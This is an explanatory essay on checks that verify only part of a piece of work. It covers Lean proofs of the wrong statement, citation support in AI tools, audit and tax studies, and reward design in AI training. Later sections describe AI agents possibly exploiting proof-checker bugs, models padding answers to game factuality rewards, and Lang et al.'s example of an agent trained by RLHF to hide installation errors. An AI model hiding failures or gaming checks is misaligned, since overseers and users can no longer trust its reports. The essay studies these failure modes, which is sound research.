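AI proofs of open problems are subject to a selection effect, because a system is more likely to prove formal versions that are wrong in a way that makes them easy. As an invented example, suppose a system attempts 100 formal versions, of which 10 are accidentally easy and 90 are faithful. If it proves 8 of the easy ones and 9 of the faithful ones, nearly half of its 17 proofs are of the wrong theorem, although only a tenth of the statements were wrong. If a stronger system proves the same 8 easy ones and 54 of the faithful ones, only 13% of its proofs are of the wrong theorem.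 A surprising success by a weak prover therefore deserves more suspicion than one by a strong prover.

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover from Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124 on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's *Erdős Problems* website. The problem concerns which whole numbers are sums of powers of certain other numbers. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof, but the formal version was much easier than the one in a 1996 paper by Paul Erdős and his co-authors because it lacked a condition. Erdős himself had left out that condition when he later restated the problem, so a person who compared the Lean code with his later wording would have found no mistake. Checking the statement also required knowing the problem's history.

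A formal proof may also cover only part of a paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena Project looked at 290 theorems with such code and found that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could assume that it does.

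A written description can differ greatly from the formal theorem it describes, even when the proof is sound. *The Footprint Moved*, from the anonymous website Artificial Wasteland, audits 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, yet thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Nobody had changed the theorems; the overstatement was in the prose, which kernels do not check. The site's author chose both the files and the standard, so the audit does not show how common such overstatement is elsewhere.

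Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. A formal statement relies on definitions, and an error in any of them can change its meaning. The Xena Project gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Experts check Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, by hand, but most of these definitions are not in it. The Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

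According to the Xena Project, the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes, because if a faulty definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and could have no proof. But if a definition were too broad, it could let in groups that don't belong, and the proof might still succeed, so only someone who read the definitions would notice the mistake.

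In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as fast as possible. They warn that a poor effort would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of primes. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much code in a day, but by the following afternoon the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

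The statement was the easy part because mathematicians had prepared it in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. Experts in number theory and in Lean had vetted that statement before anyone had a proof. Alpöge therefore had to prove a statement that other people had written.

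The reviewers still had to check that the code did not prove something else under the same name. They wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), a log of the checks, records a further test that compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies byte for byte, which ruled out altered definitions. The log also shows that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could have let the proof assume what it was supposed to establish.

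The remaining risk was an error in the kernel itself. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, which would be a clear case of reward hacking. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being told to.

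Breitner and others responded by building checkers that come with their own proof of correctness. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers written in different programming languages. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran these checks on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute code, so hidden instructions in the original files could not interfere.

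The correctness of the result still depends on people correctly reading one short statement and the well-used definitions behind it. Few other theorems have statements that are so easy to check. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib when the Xena Project described it. Even a certified proof may not show mathematicians why the theorem is true, and the kernel doesn't check whether it does.

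### Proofs about software

Formal proofs can also replace tests for some properties of software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first patched bugs it had found.

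The proofs about a library for RISC-V computer chips establish that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary tests could try only a few of those inputs. But the proofs do not cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once, and a program that never crashes can still calculate the wrong result. Someone who reads only that the library is "formally verified" would not know these limits.

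### Citations that exist and citations that support

For a cited text, the routine check is whether the source exists, and the fuller one is whether it supports the claim.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested commercial AI tools for legal research on about 200 questions. The tools search databases of real legal documents before they answer, and LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, meaning that they made a false statement or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement.

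One of LexisNexis's answers relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case is real and contains the test, so a lawyer who opened it would still have to check whether it was good law to find the error. Magesh and colleagues' rate includes errors like this as well as unsupported citations, so it can't be compared directly with rates from studies that count only unsupported citations.

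Medical answers have a similar problem. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, which splits an answer into statements and compares each with its cited sources. Wu and colleagues applied it to seven language models and 800 medical questions, and doctors' independent assessments supported its results. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their cited sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support.

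Nearly half of GPT-4o's answers contained at least one unsupported statement, so more than half were fully supported. If unsupported statements fell at random, at a rate of 30%, only about a third of answers with three statements would be fully supported (0.7³ ≈ 34%), and even fewer of the longer ones. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in some of the answers. A reader who finds one unsupported citation thus has reason to distrust the others in the same answer, as with the careless process in the earlier example.

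Haque and colleagues' 2026 study of financial briefings also found many unsupported claims, though the rate varied widely between tools.

Some evidence suggests that invented citations have become less common, but it does not show that real but misused ones have replaced them. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were invented, compared with 18% from GPT-4. Neither model was searching the web. A tool that retrieves a page before citing it has less occasion to invent one, but invented references still reached a government in 2025, in the Deloitte report.

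The second half is harder to establish, because misused citations can become a larger share of the errors without becoming more common. Suppose that 20 of every 100 citations are invented and another 10 are real but do not support the claim. A search tool then reduces the invented ones to 1 and leaves the other 10 unchanged. This composition effect raises misused citations from a third of the faulty ones to 91%. If the tool instead attached irrelevant pages to the 19 claims that used to have invented references, there might be 29 misused citations, which would be an adaptation effect. A reader who checked only whether the sources exist would see the same improvement in both cases.

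No study appears to have tracked the rates of invented and misused citations over time with the same questions and the same definition of support. Existing figures come from different subjects, tools and graders, and the choice of grader alone can change the figures a great deal, as it did for Reddit's AI search tool. A comparison of successive tools would need to count invented citations, misused citations and uncited claims separately, each as a share of all claims, because a tool could also improve its record by citing less.

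## How audited people and firms respond to partial checks

A review of finished code or citations shows where errors remain, but it rarely shows whether they are there because of the check. Audit studies sometimes can show this, because governments have tightened checks on some people but not others, or on some lines of a tax return but not others. Researchers can look for an adaptation effect by comparing what people did with and without the stricter check. Most errors in these studies are deliberate, but the theory behind the studies also covers honest people with limited time.

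### When pay for one task drains another

Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores argue that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model that shows when these critics are right.

Suppose an analyst who writes briefings divides effort between getting the figures right (t₁) and explaining them (t₂). The employer can measure only the accuracy of the figures, and does so imperfectly. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. Effort costs the analyst C(t₁, t₂), but the analyst likes the job enough to do some of both tasks without a bonus.

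The analyst works on the figures until a little more effort would cost as much as the bonus it earns. Nobody pays extra for explanations, so the analyst works on those until a little more effort would start to be a burden. A higher bonus always raises effort on the figures. Its effect on the explanations depends on how the two tasks interact:

- The tasks are *substitutes* if work on one makes work on the other more costly, perhaps because both have to fit into the same day.
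- They are *complements* if work on one makes the other easier. An analyst who reads the accounts closely to get the figures right may also find the explanation easier to write.

An invented cost function illustrates the difference, C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁t₂ − k(t₁ + t₂), where c is positive for substitutes and negative for complements, and k is how much the analyst enjoys the work. The analyst chooses effort so that t₁ + c·t₂ = k + α and t₂ + c·t₁ = k. The table uses c = ½ and k = 6 for substitutes, and c = −½ and k = 2 for complements, so that both cases start from the same effort levels.

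| Case | Effort with no bonus | Effort with a bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Figures 4, explanations 4 | Figures 8, explanations 2 |
| Complements | Figures 4, explanations 4 | Figures 8, explanations 6 |

The bonus doubles the effort on figures in both cases, so an employer who looks only at the figures can't tell whether the explanations got better or worse.

The best bonus also depends on whether the two kinds of effort are complements or substitutes. If we ignore measurement error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for this example reduces to α = B₁ − c·B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are what a unit of each kind of effort is worth to the employer. If effort on figures is worth 3 and effort on explanations 6, the best bonus is 6 for complements and zero for substitutes. With substitutes, the employer should therefore pay a flat wage even if it can measure the figures perfectly. Measurement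 error pushes the bonus closer to zero, because a cautious worker wants compensation for pay that depends on luck.

In the extreme case, a worker cares only about the total amount of effort, not how it is divided among tasks, so any bonus for one task draws all the effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder with such a bonus would neglect careful work and helpful advice, which the owner values but can't measure.

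The model also fits how fast-food chains pay the people who run their restaurants. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus would have little reason to look after the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the company. The model can explain this pattern, but the two groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't test the model.

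### Announced and random checks

A checker with a limited budget also has to decide whether to reveal what it will check. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, treats this as a problem of where to put police on a road.

Suppose 10 patrols can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth $5 per mile to a driver. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down on those 10 miles and speed on the other 90. If the police keep their positions secret and choose them at random, each mile has a 10% chance of a patrol. With a fine of $100, the expected fine is $10 per mile, so drivers slow down everywhere. With a fine of $40, the expected fine is $4 per mile, so drivers speed everywhere, and the police would have done better to announce their positions and slow drivers down on 10 miles.

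The general condition for deterrence is:

probability of a check × penalty > gain from the violation

The probability is the chance that a check happens and leads to the penalty. Random checks work well when they satisfy this condition across the whole road, but they may deter nobody if they are spread too thin to do so.

Lazear concludes that teachers should tell students who find learning hard exactly what a school test will cover. Otherwise, each topic has only a small chance of being on the test, and these students may decide that none is worth learning. Students who learn easily will study the whole syllabus if they don't know what will be tested, so telling them would make them learn less.

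The police can also choose something between full secrecy and full disclosure. With the $40 fine, they could announce that all 10 patrols will be somewhere on a particular 70-mile stretch. The chance of a patrol on each of those miles rises to 14%, the expected fine rises to $5.71, and drivers slow down on 70 miles instead of 10. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, use related reasoning to show that occasional bursts of intense policing can be part of the strategy that minimises crime.

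None of these strategies helps with things that nobody can check. Suppose that in the report with 120 checkable claims and 80 uncheckable ones, inventing a claim saves the writer $10 and costs $200 if the reader finds out. If the reader checks 12 of the 120 at random, the expected penalty for inventing any one of them is $20, which is enough to deter the writer. The reader can't catch an invented claim among the other 80, so the expected penalty for those is zero, however large the fine.

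### Road projects in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested announced audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In a randomly chosen group of areas, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come, and later received a letter describing what the audit would cover.

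To find out how much money went missing, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much material each road contained. Surveyors collected local prices and wages, and the team compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. Some sand and gravel is lost during construction even when nobody steals any, so the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

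In villages that were not promised audits, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were. The estimated effect ranged from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and Olken puts it at about 8. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, since villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

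Even in villages without the promised audits, reported prices were nearly correct and essentially all of the missing money came from overstated quantities. Quantities are harder to check than prices, because anyone can look up the price of gravel, but finding out how much gravel is in a road requires digging.

The auditors inspected the accounts and the construction site but did not check whether the workers were related to the people in charge. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head became 14 points more likely. These are large changes, because only 30% of households had such work. Officials may have replaced theft with favours for their families.

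Another possible explanation is that officials under scrutiny wanted a better road and hired people they trusted. If so, they should also have hired more people with many other social ties in the village, but Olken found no significant increase. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken considers this evidence suggestive but "by no means definitive". Even if officials were favouring their relatives, the villages probably gained overall, because a relative who gets a job may still do the work, while stolen gravel adds nothing to the road.

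Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. This is consistent with the deterrence condition because audits rarely led to punishment, so the probability in the condition was far below 100%. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, which do not prove theft.

### Tax returns in Ecuador

In Ecuador, companies could respond to a check on one line of their tax return by changing another line. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied almost 8,000 notices that the tax authority sent to companies in 2011 and 2012. The authority had compared each company's reported revenue with other records, such as purchases reported by its customers. It told the companies that they had reported too little revenue and asked for corrected returns. Many companies ignored the notices, and only 11% to 19%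 in each round sent a correction.

Among companies that raised their reported revenue, the size of the increase depended on what the notice revealed. In two rounds, the notice gave the authority's own revenue figure, and these companies added 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between that figure and their own. More than a third of the companies that sent a correction matched the authority's figure exactly. In the other round, the notice mentioned a gap without giving its size, and companies added only 36 cents per dollar, presumably because they underestimated how much the authority knew.

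But tax depends on profit, and companies also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each added dollar of revenue. Taxable profit therefore rose by only about 4 cents for each dollar of the original gap. The authority collected about $2 million from the notices. It would have collected about $23 million from the companies that responded if they had matched its revenue figures and changed nothing else.

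Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the companies had just forgotten some sales along with the costs of making them. Of the companies that raised their revenue, 38% had originally reported none, which is hard to do by accident. If a company had forgotten part of its business, the profit rate on that part should resemble the rate on the rest, but the two were unrelated. The added costs also tended to be in categories that are hard to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs". Some of the costs may still have been real, because companies sometimes leave out genuine costs to look smaller.

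The study is an unusually clear example of adaptation because all of the sales had taken place years earlier, so the notices could change only what companies reported. The revenue line became more accurate and the cost line probably became less accurate. The error in reported profit hardly changed, although an official who rechecked only revenue would have seen a great improvement.

### Customs in the Philippines

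Switching was harder for importers in the Philippines. Around 1990, the government required goods from nine countries to be inspected abroad, to stop importers from understating the goods' value to avoid duties. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split large shipments or understated their value to get under the limit. During 1990, the government lowered the limit to $2,500 and then to $500.

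*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) compared imports from the nine countries with imports from countries that did not need inspections. Shipments valued between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7% of imports relative to the comparison group, so the new limit reduced the kind of avoidance it targeted. But shipments to export processing zones, where companies paid no duties and needed no inspections, rose by 2.7% of imports. Yang could not rule out that total avoidance stayed the same, or that it fell or rose moderately. Some of the shift may also have been legal, because a manufacturer could move its factory into a zone.

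To use a zone, an importer had to set up a business there or find a partner, which was expensive at first but made each later shipment cheap. Yang's model shows how enforcement can backfire under these conditions. An importer who smuggles a share *s* of its goods gains T·s − g·s² − F, where T is the duty on all its goods, g measures how quickly the risk grows, and F is the cost of setting up. The gain is largest when *s* = T/(2g), where it equals T²/(4g) − F.

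In an invented example, T is 10. Splitting shipments has g = 10 and no set-up cost, so the importer would smuggle 50% and gain 2.5. Using a zone has g = 6.25 and a set-up cost of 2, so the importer would smuggle 80% but gain only 2. It therefore splits shipments. The government then doubles the risk of splitting. The importer would now smuggle 25% and gain 1.25 by splitting, but it can still gain 2 by using the zone. It moves to the zone, and the new check raises smuggling from 50% to 80%.

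For a smaller importer with T = 5, the zone is not worth the set-up cost. The importer keeps splitting shipments, and its smuggling falls from 25% to 12.5%. The model predicts that importers with more duty at stake are more likely to switch, and Yang found larger shifts for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. Yang's finding also suggests that importers were trying to avoid the duties, not just the delay of an inspection.

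### Income the tax authority can see

US tax data show the same pattern on a much larger scale but give less evidence about its cause. Employers report wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and withhold tax from them, and taxpayers report 99% of wage income accurately, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The misreporting rate is about 55% for income that others rarely or never report to the IRS, such as some income from farms, rents and small businesses. In 2022, this kind of income accounted for 47% of the tax lost because individuals understated what they owed, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*.

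The difference is too large to be mainly chance, but it does not show what would happen if the IRS could see more. Wage earners have less opportunity to cheat because their employer has already sent in the tax, and people who want to hide income may choose self-employment. The 2022 figures are also projections, based largely on audits for 2014 to 2016. They show where the errors are, but not that checks on wages pushed people to hide other income.

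### Choosing who takes the test

Schools can improve a checked result, such as their average test score, by changing which students take the test. Figlio (2005), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, compared punishments in 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two students and both had earlier test scores. Schools always tended to punish the lower-scoring student more harshly, but the difference grew substantially around the time of the tests, and only in grades that took them. A suspended student may miss the test, so the school's average can rise without anyone learning more.

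### Random audits in Brazil

Partial checks do not always move wrongdoing elsewhere. Brazil's federal government used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those that had not.

These audits should be harder to evade than the Ecuadorian notices. A mayor could not know when the lottery would pick the town, and auditors could examine many aspects of how it had spent the money, while the notices concerned a single number. But the measure of corruption came from the audits themselves, so the comparison would overstate the improvement if mayors had moved their wrongdoing to locally raised money or to methods that auditors miss.

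Differences in how hard it was to switch can explain much of the variation between these studies. Ecuadorian companies only had to type a larger number in another box, and the offset was almost complete. Philippine importers had to pay to use a zone, and those with the most at stake were the most likely to switch. In Indonesia, giving jobs to relatives was a poor substitute for stealing cash, so the audits still saved money. However, these comparisons are across different countries and crimes, and no single experiment varied the difficulty of switching.

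### Liars and checkable details

Psychologists have used the same kind of adaptation to detect lies. In *Exploiting liars' verbal strategies by examining the verifiability of details*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) reasoned that liars should prefer details nobody can check, because details make a story more convincing but an investigator may check them. "I walked by the river and thought about my job" is safer for a liar than "I paid by card at the café on the corner at ten past three". In this *verifiability approach*, an investigator counts the checkable details, such as activities with a named person or purchases that leave a record, and treats a low count, or a low share of all details, as a sign of lying.

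Even if liars give fewer checkable details on average, counting those details can be a poor way to judge an individual statement. If the counts for truthful and false statements followed two bell curves half a standard deviation apart, the best cut-off would classify only about 60% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Investigators can try to widen the difference between honest and dishonest accounts by telling people that they will check the details. An honest person can then add names and receipts, while a liar has few to add. This resembles an announced audit, except that the investigator also learns from what people leave out.

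Critics of the approach point out that most of the evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers lied because researchers asked them to, with little at stake. Raters must also decide which details count as checkable, and they may disagree. An honest person who spent the evening alone has few checkable details to offer. The same problem would arise with AI reports, since a careful forecast contains fewer checkable claims than a list of past sales. A low share of checkable claims is more informative when a reader compares reports on the same question.

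### What carries over to a model in training

The officials and companies in these studies mostly knew what they were doing, but adapting to partial checks does not require intent. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever produced them. If briefings with more correct figures and weaker explanations score higher, the model will write more of them, even without anything like a plan to deceive.

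Two conditions are still necessary. First, there must be an incentive, meaning that answers which neglect the unchecked part score higher on average. The checked and unchecked parts may be substitutes, as when figures and explanations compete for space in a briefing with a length limit, or complements, as when a habit of reading sources carefully could improve both. Second, the model must sometimes write the higher-scoring kind of briefing already, because training can reinforce only what the model does. Like the set-up cost for Philippine importers, this requirement can leave a profitable alternative unused for a long time.

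The deterrence condition also applies to average rewards in AI training. If developers choose grading criteria at random for each answer, training makes a violation less common only if its average penalty is larger than what it gains elsewhere in the score. A criterion they never apply doesn't affect the reward, just as a patrol that never visits a mile of road doesn't affect the expected fine there.

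The deterrent effect of a future audit carries over less easily to AI models. Indonesian officials stole less before any auditor arrived because they could foresee the consequences. Reinforcement learning changes a model through rewards it has received, so a threatened check that never affects a reward does not change the updates. A model may still behave differently when its instructions mention an audit, but whether it does depends on what it has already learned about audits.

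People also have motives besides the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analyst explains the figures reasonably well without a bonus because the work is enjoyable up to a point. A model's nearest equivalent is a habit from earlier training, such as explaining a figure after stating it. Later training that rewards only the figures does not directly reinforce that habit, which may persist, fade or improve along with the figures.

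## What a model learns when the reward checks only part of its output

Reinforcement learning gives each answer a single score, so the reward's designer has to decide how the unchecked part of an answer affects that score. The designer can count unchecked claims as correct, leave them out of the calculation, or have a judge score them on how they look, and each choice rewards a different kind of answer.

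### Claims that count as correct until somebody objects

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between an answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A claim that no document addresses can't contradict any of them, so it doesn't lower the reward.

Suppose a briefing makes 10 claims that the documents address, and each has an independent 5% chance of contradicting them. The briefing earns the reward 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the model replaces five of those claims with ones that no document addresses, it earns the reward 77% of the time (0.95⁵), whether or not the new claims are true. Deleting the five claims would have the same effect and is closer to what the designers wanted, which was to leave room for "I don't know". The reward therefore discourages false claims that the verifier can catch, but it treats an uncheckable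 guess the same as silence. The training method also penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour, which limits how far it can shift towards uncheckable claims. Learning only from failed checks, as Xu and colleagues do, avoids treating a passed check as proof that the output is correct.

User edits can create the same kind of label. When somebody corrects an AI draft, the company behind the tool can keep both versions and train on them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three ways to do this. A reader might correct two figures in a 20-sentence briefing but leave in a wrong forecast that they never examined.

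- *Fine-tuning on the edited text* trains the model to reproduce all 20 sentences. It learns the corrected figures and the wrong forecast.
- *Preference learning* trains the model to favour the edited version over the original. Both versions contain the forecast, so the comparison has little to teach about it.
- *Learning from edit cost* penalises the model according to how much the reader changed. The two figures cost something and the forecast costs nothing.

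Misra and colleagues call it an "empty edit" when the reader changes nothing, and assign it a cost of zero. A reader who checked every sentence and found no errors leaves the same record as one who forwarded the briefing unread. Fine-tuning treats both drafts as perfect examples, edit cost gives both the best possible score, and preference learning ignores both because each draft is identical to its edited version.

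Misra and colleagues point out that users may improve a response only partly, and that fine-tuning on the edited text can then give poor results. Their mathematical guarantees assume that a user has at least a small chance of turning any draft into the best possible one. The guarantees don't cover a reader who never checks forecasts, because that reader has no chance of correcting a wrong one.

Edits can also contain information that the model never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied notes that an AI tool had drafted from doctor-patient conversations. They estimate that in 30,000 visits, more than 45% of the notes edited by clinicians contain at least one edit that the model's inputs do not support. The clinician may have seen a new lab result or had an unrecorded conversation with a nurse. The edit can be accurate, but a model that trains on it learns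 to write such details without evidence.

Real edits of this kind are not public, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them. They had small language models draft summaries of hospital stays and a larger model revise each draft to match the summary a clinician had written. After training on the revised drafts, the small models wrote summaries that were closer to the clinicians' but less accurate. For one of the three models, overlap with the medical terms in clinicians' summaries rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy.

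This filter examines only what the clinician changed, so an error that the clinician overlooked stays in the training data. The experiment does not show how much harm that does, because the simulated clinician compared the whole draft with a finished summary, which busy clinicians don't have.

### Claims left out of the score

Other rewards cover only the claims that a checker can extract and test. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), an automatic tool called VeriScore extracts the verifiable claims from an answer and looks for evidence for them. If it extracts T claims and finds support for F of them, the main part of the reward is F/(T + 1). Sentences with no verifiable claims don't change F or T.

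Suppose 8 of an answer's 10 verifiable claims have support, which gives a score of 8/11 (0.73). The model can raise the score to 10/11 (0.91) by correcting the two unsupported claims. It can also reach 8/9 (0.89) by making those claims too vague for VeriScore to extract, or 18/21 (0.86) by adding 10 true claims unrelated to the question. The reward has two other terms, one for detail and one for answers that an AI judge prefers to a reference answer. The judge's term should discourage vagueness and padding if it has enough weight.

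Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model with this reward and found that the relevance term contributed little. Of the biographies the model wrote, 36% contained claims that were true but irrelevant, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their figures do not show that training caused the padding. Although the reward favored padding, the average number of irrelevant supported claims per biography fell from 1.4 before training to 1.1 after it. A longer run might have increased the padding, since the researchers used far fewer training steps than the original method.

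A model trained with FAITH, a method built for short questions, scored well by writing less. On biographies, it had the highest share of supported claims of any model tested, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

VeriScore gives a claim for which it finds no evidence the same "unsupported" label as a false one. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and where they agreed with each other, VeriScore had correctly judged 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on these labels discourages a model from inventing facts, but also from making true statements about poorly documented subjects.

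### Claims judged on appearance

When human raters or AI judges score explanations they cannot test, training favours answers that look right. Experiments with human evaluators have measured this effect, and it also follows from theory. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did.

In Lang and colleagues' model, an AI agent takes a series of actions with some true value G. The evaluator sees only an *observation*, such as a log file, and has a *belief*, which is a probability for each series of events that could have produced that log. The evaluator values the log at G_obs, the average of G over those possibilities, weighted by the belief. It compares pairs of logs and tends to choose the one with the higher G_obs. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns G_obs and trains the agent to maximise it.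 The evaluator in this model values the right things, and its only flaw is that it can't see everything the agent did.

When G_obs is higher than G, the evaluator overestimates the agent, and when it is lower, the evaluator underestimates it. Lang and colleagues average each error over everything the agent does, and use the averages to define two failures relative to an agent that does what is truly best:

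- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates the agent by more, and the agent looks better as a result.
- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the agent by less, but the agent's work is worth less. An example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if each series of events always produces the same log, and RLHF prefers an inferior agent to the best one, the inferior agent must show at least one of these failures. The reason is simple arithmetic:

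apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

RLHF chooses the worse of two agents when that agent looks better to the human evaluators. For this to happen, the evaluators must overestimate the worse agent's value more, or underestimate it less, than they do the better agent's.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. Installing only the drivers is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the log shows an error, the outcome is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user dislikes being misled.

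After a hidden failure, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers. Suppose the evaluator considers the two equally likely and so values this log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. That is better than the −4 for an honest error message. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options after installing the drivers are:

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
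|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1 | −2 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that the agent has hidden a failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

But a suspicious evaluator also causes problems. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors visible is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to overjustify, which here means attempting an installation that will probably fail because the evaluator can tell from the error message that the agent hid nothing.

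In another example, no level of trust from the evaluator produces the right behaviour. A successful installation of NumPy, a mathematics library, leaves no message unless the agent requests a long log, which the user does not want to read. The agent should install NumPy without the long log. If the evaluator trusts silence, the agent does better by skipping the installation, which looks the same as a successful one and can't fail. If the evaluator distrusts silence, the agent produces the long log. When the installation succeeds half the time and the long log carries a penalty of 1, the agent switches from producing the log to skipping the installation once the evaluator's trust passes 30%.

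### When modelling the evaluator's view helps

Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Lang and colleagues also consider a training method that uses knowledge of what the evaluator saw and believed. In the CUDA example, this method would treat −2 as the average of two unknown values, rather than as the value of a hidden failure, and try to estimate both from the evaluator's choices about other logs.

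Inferring the true values from an evaluator's choices is like solving a set of equations, and it works only if there are enough of them. The NumPy example has enough, so the choices determine the true values, up to a constant that does not affect which action is best. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the choices determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, true values of 11 and 11 produce the same choices as −9 for success with errors visible and 31 for success with errors suppressed. A training method that settled on −9 and 31 would teach the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because they would determine only the same average.

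Lang and colleagues tested both methods in four small simulations in which standard RLHF goes wrong. The method that modelled the evaluator's view found the best behaviour in three of them, but they attribute one success to luck because the feedback was ambiguous. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors.

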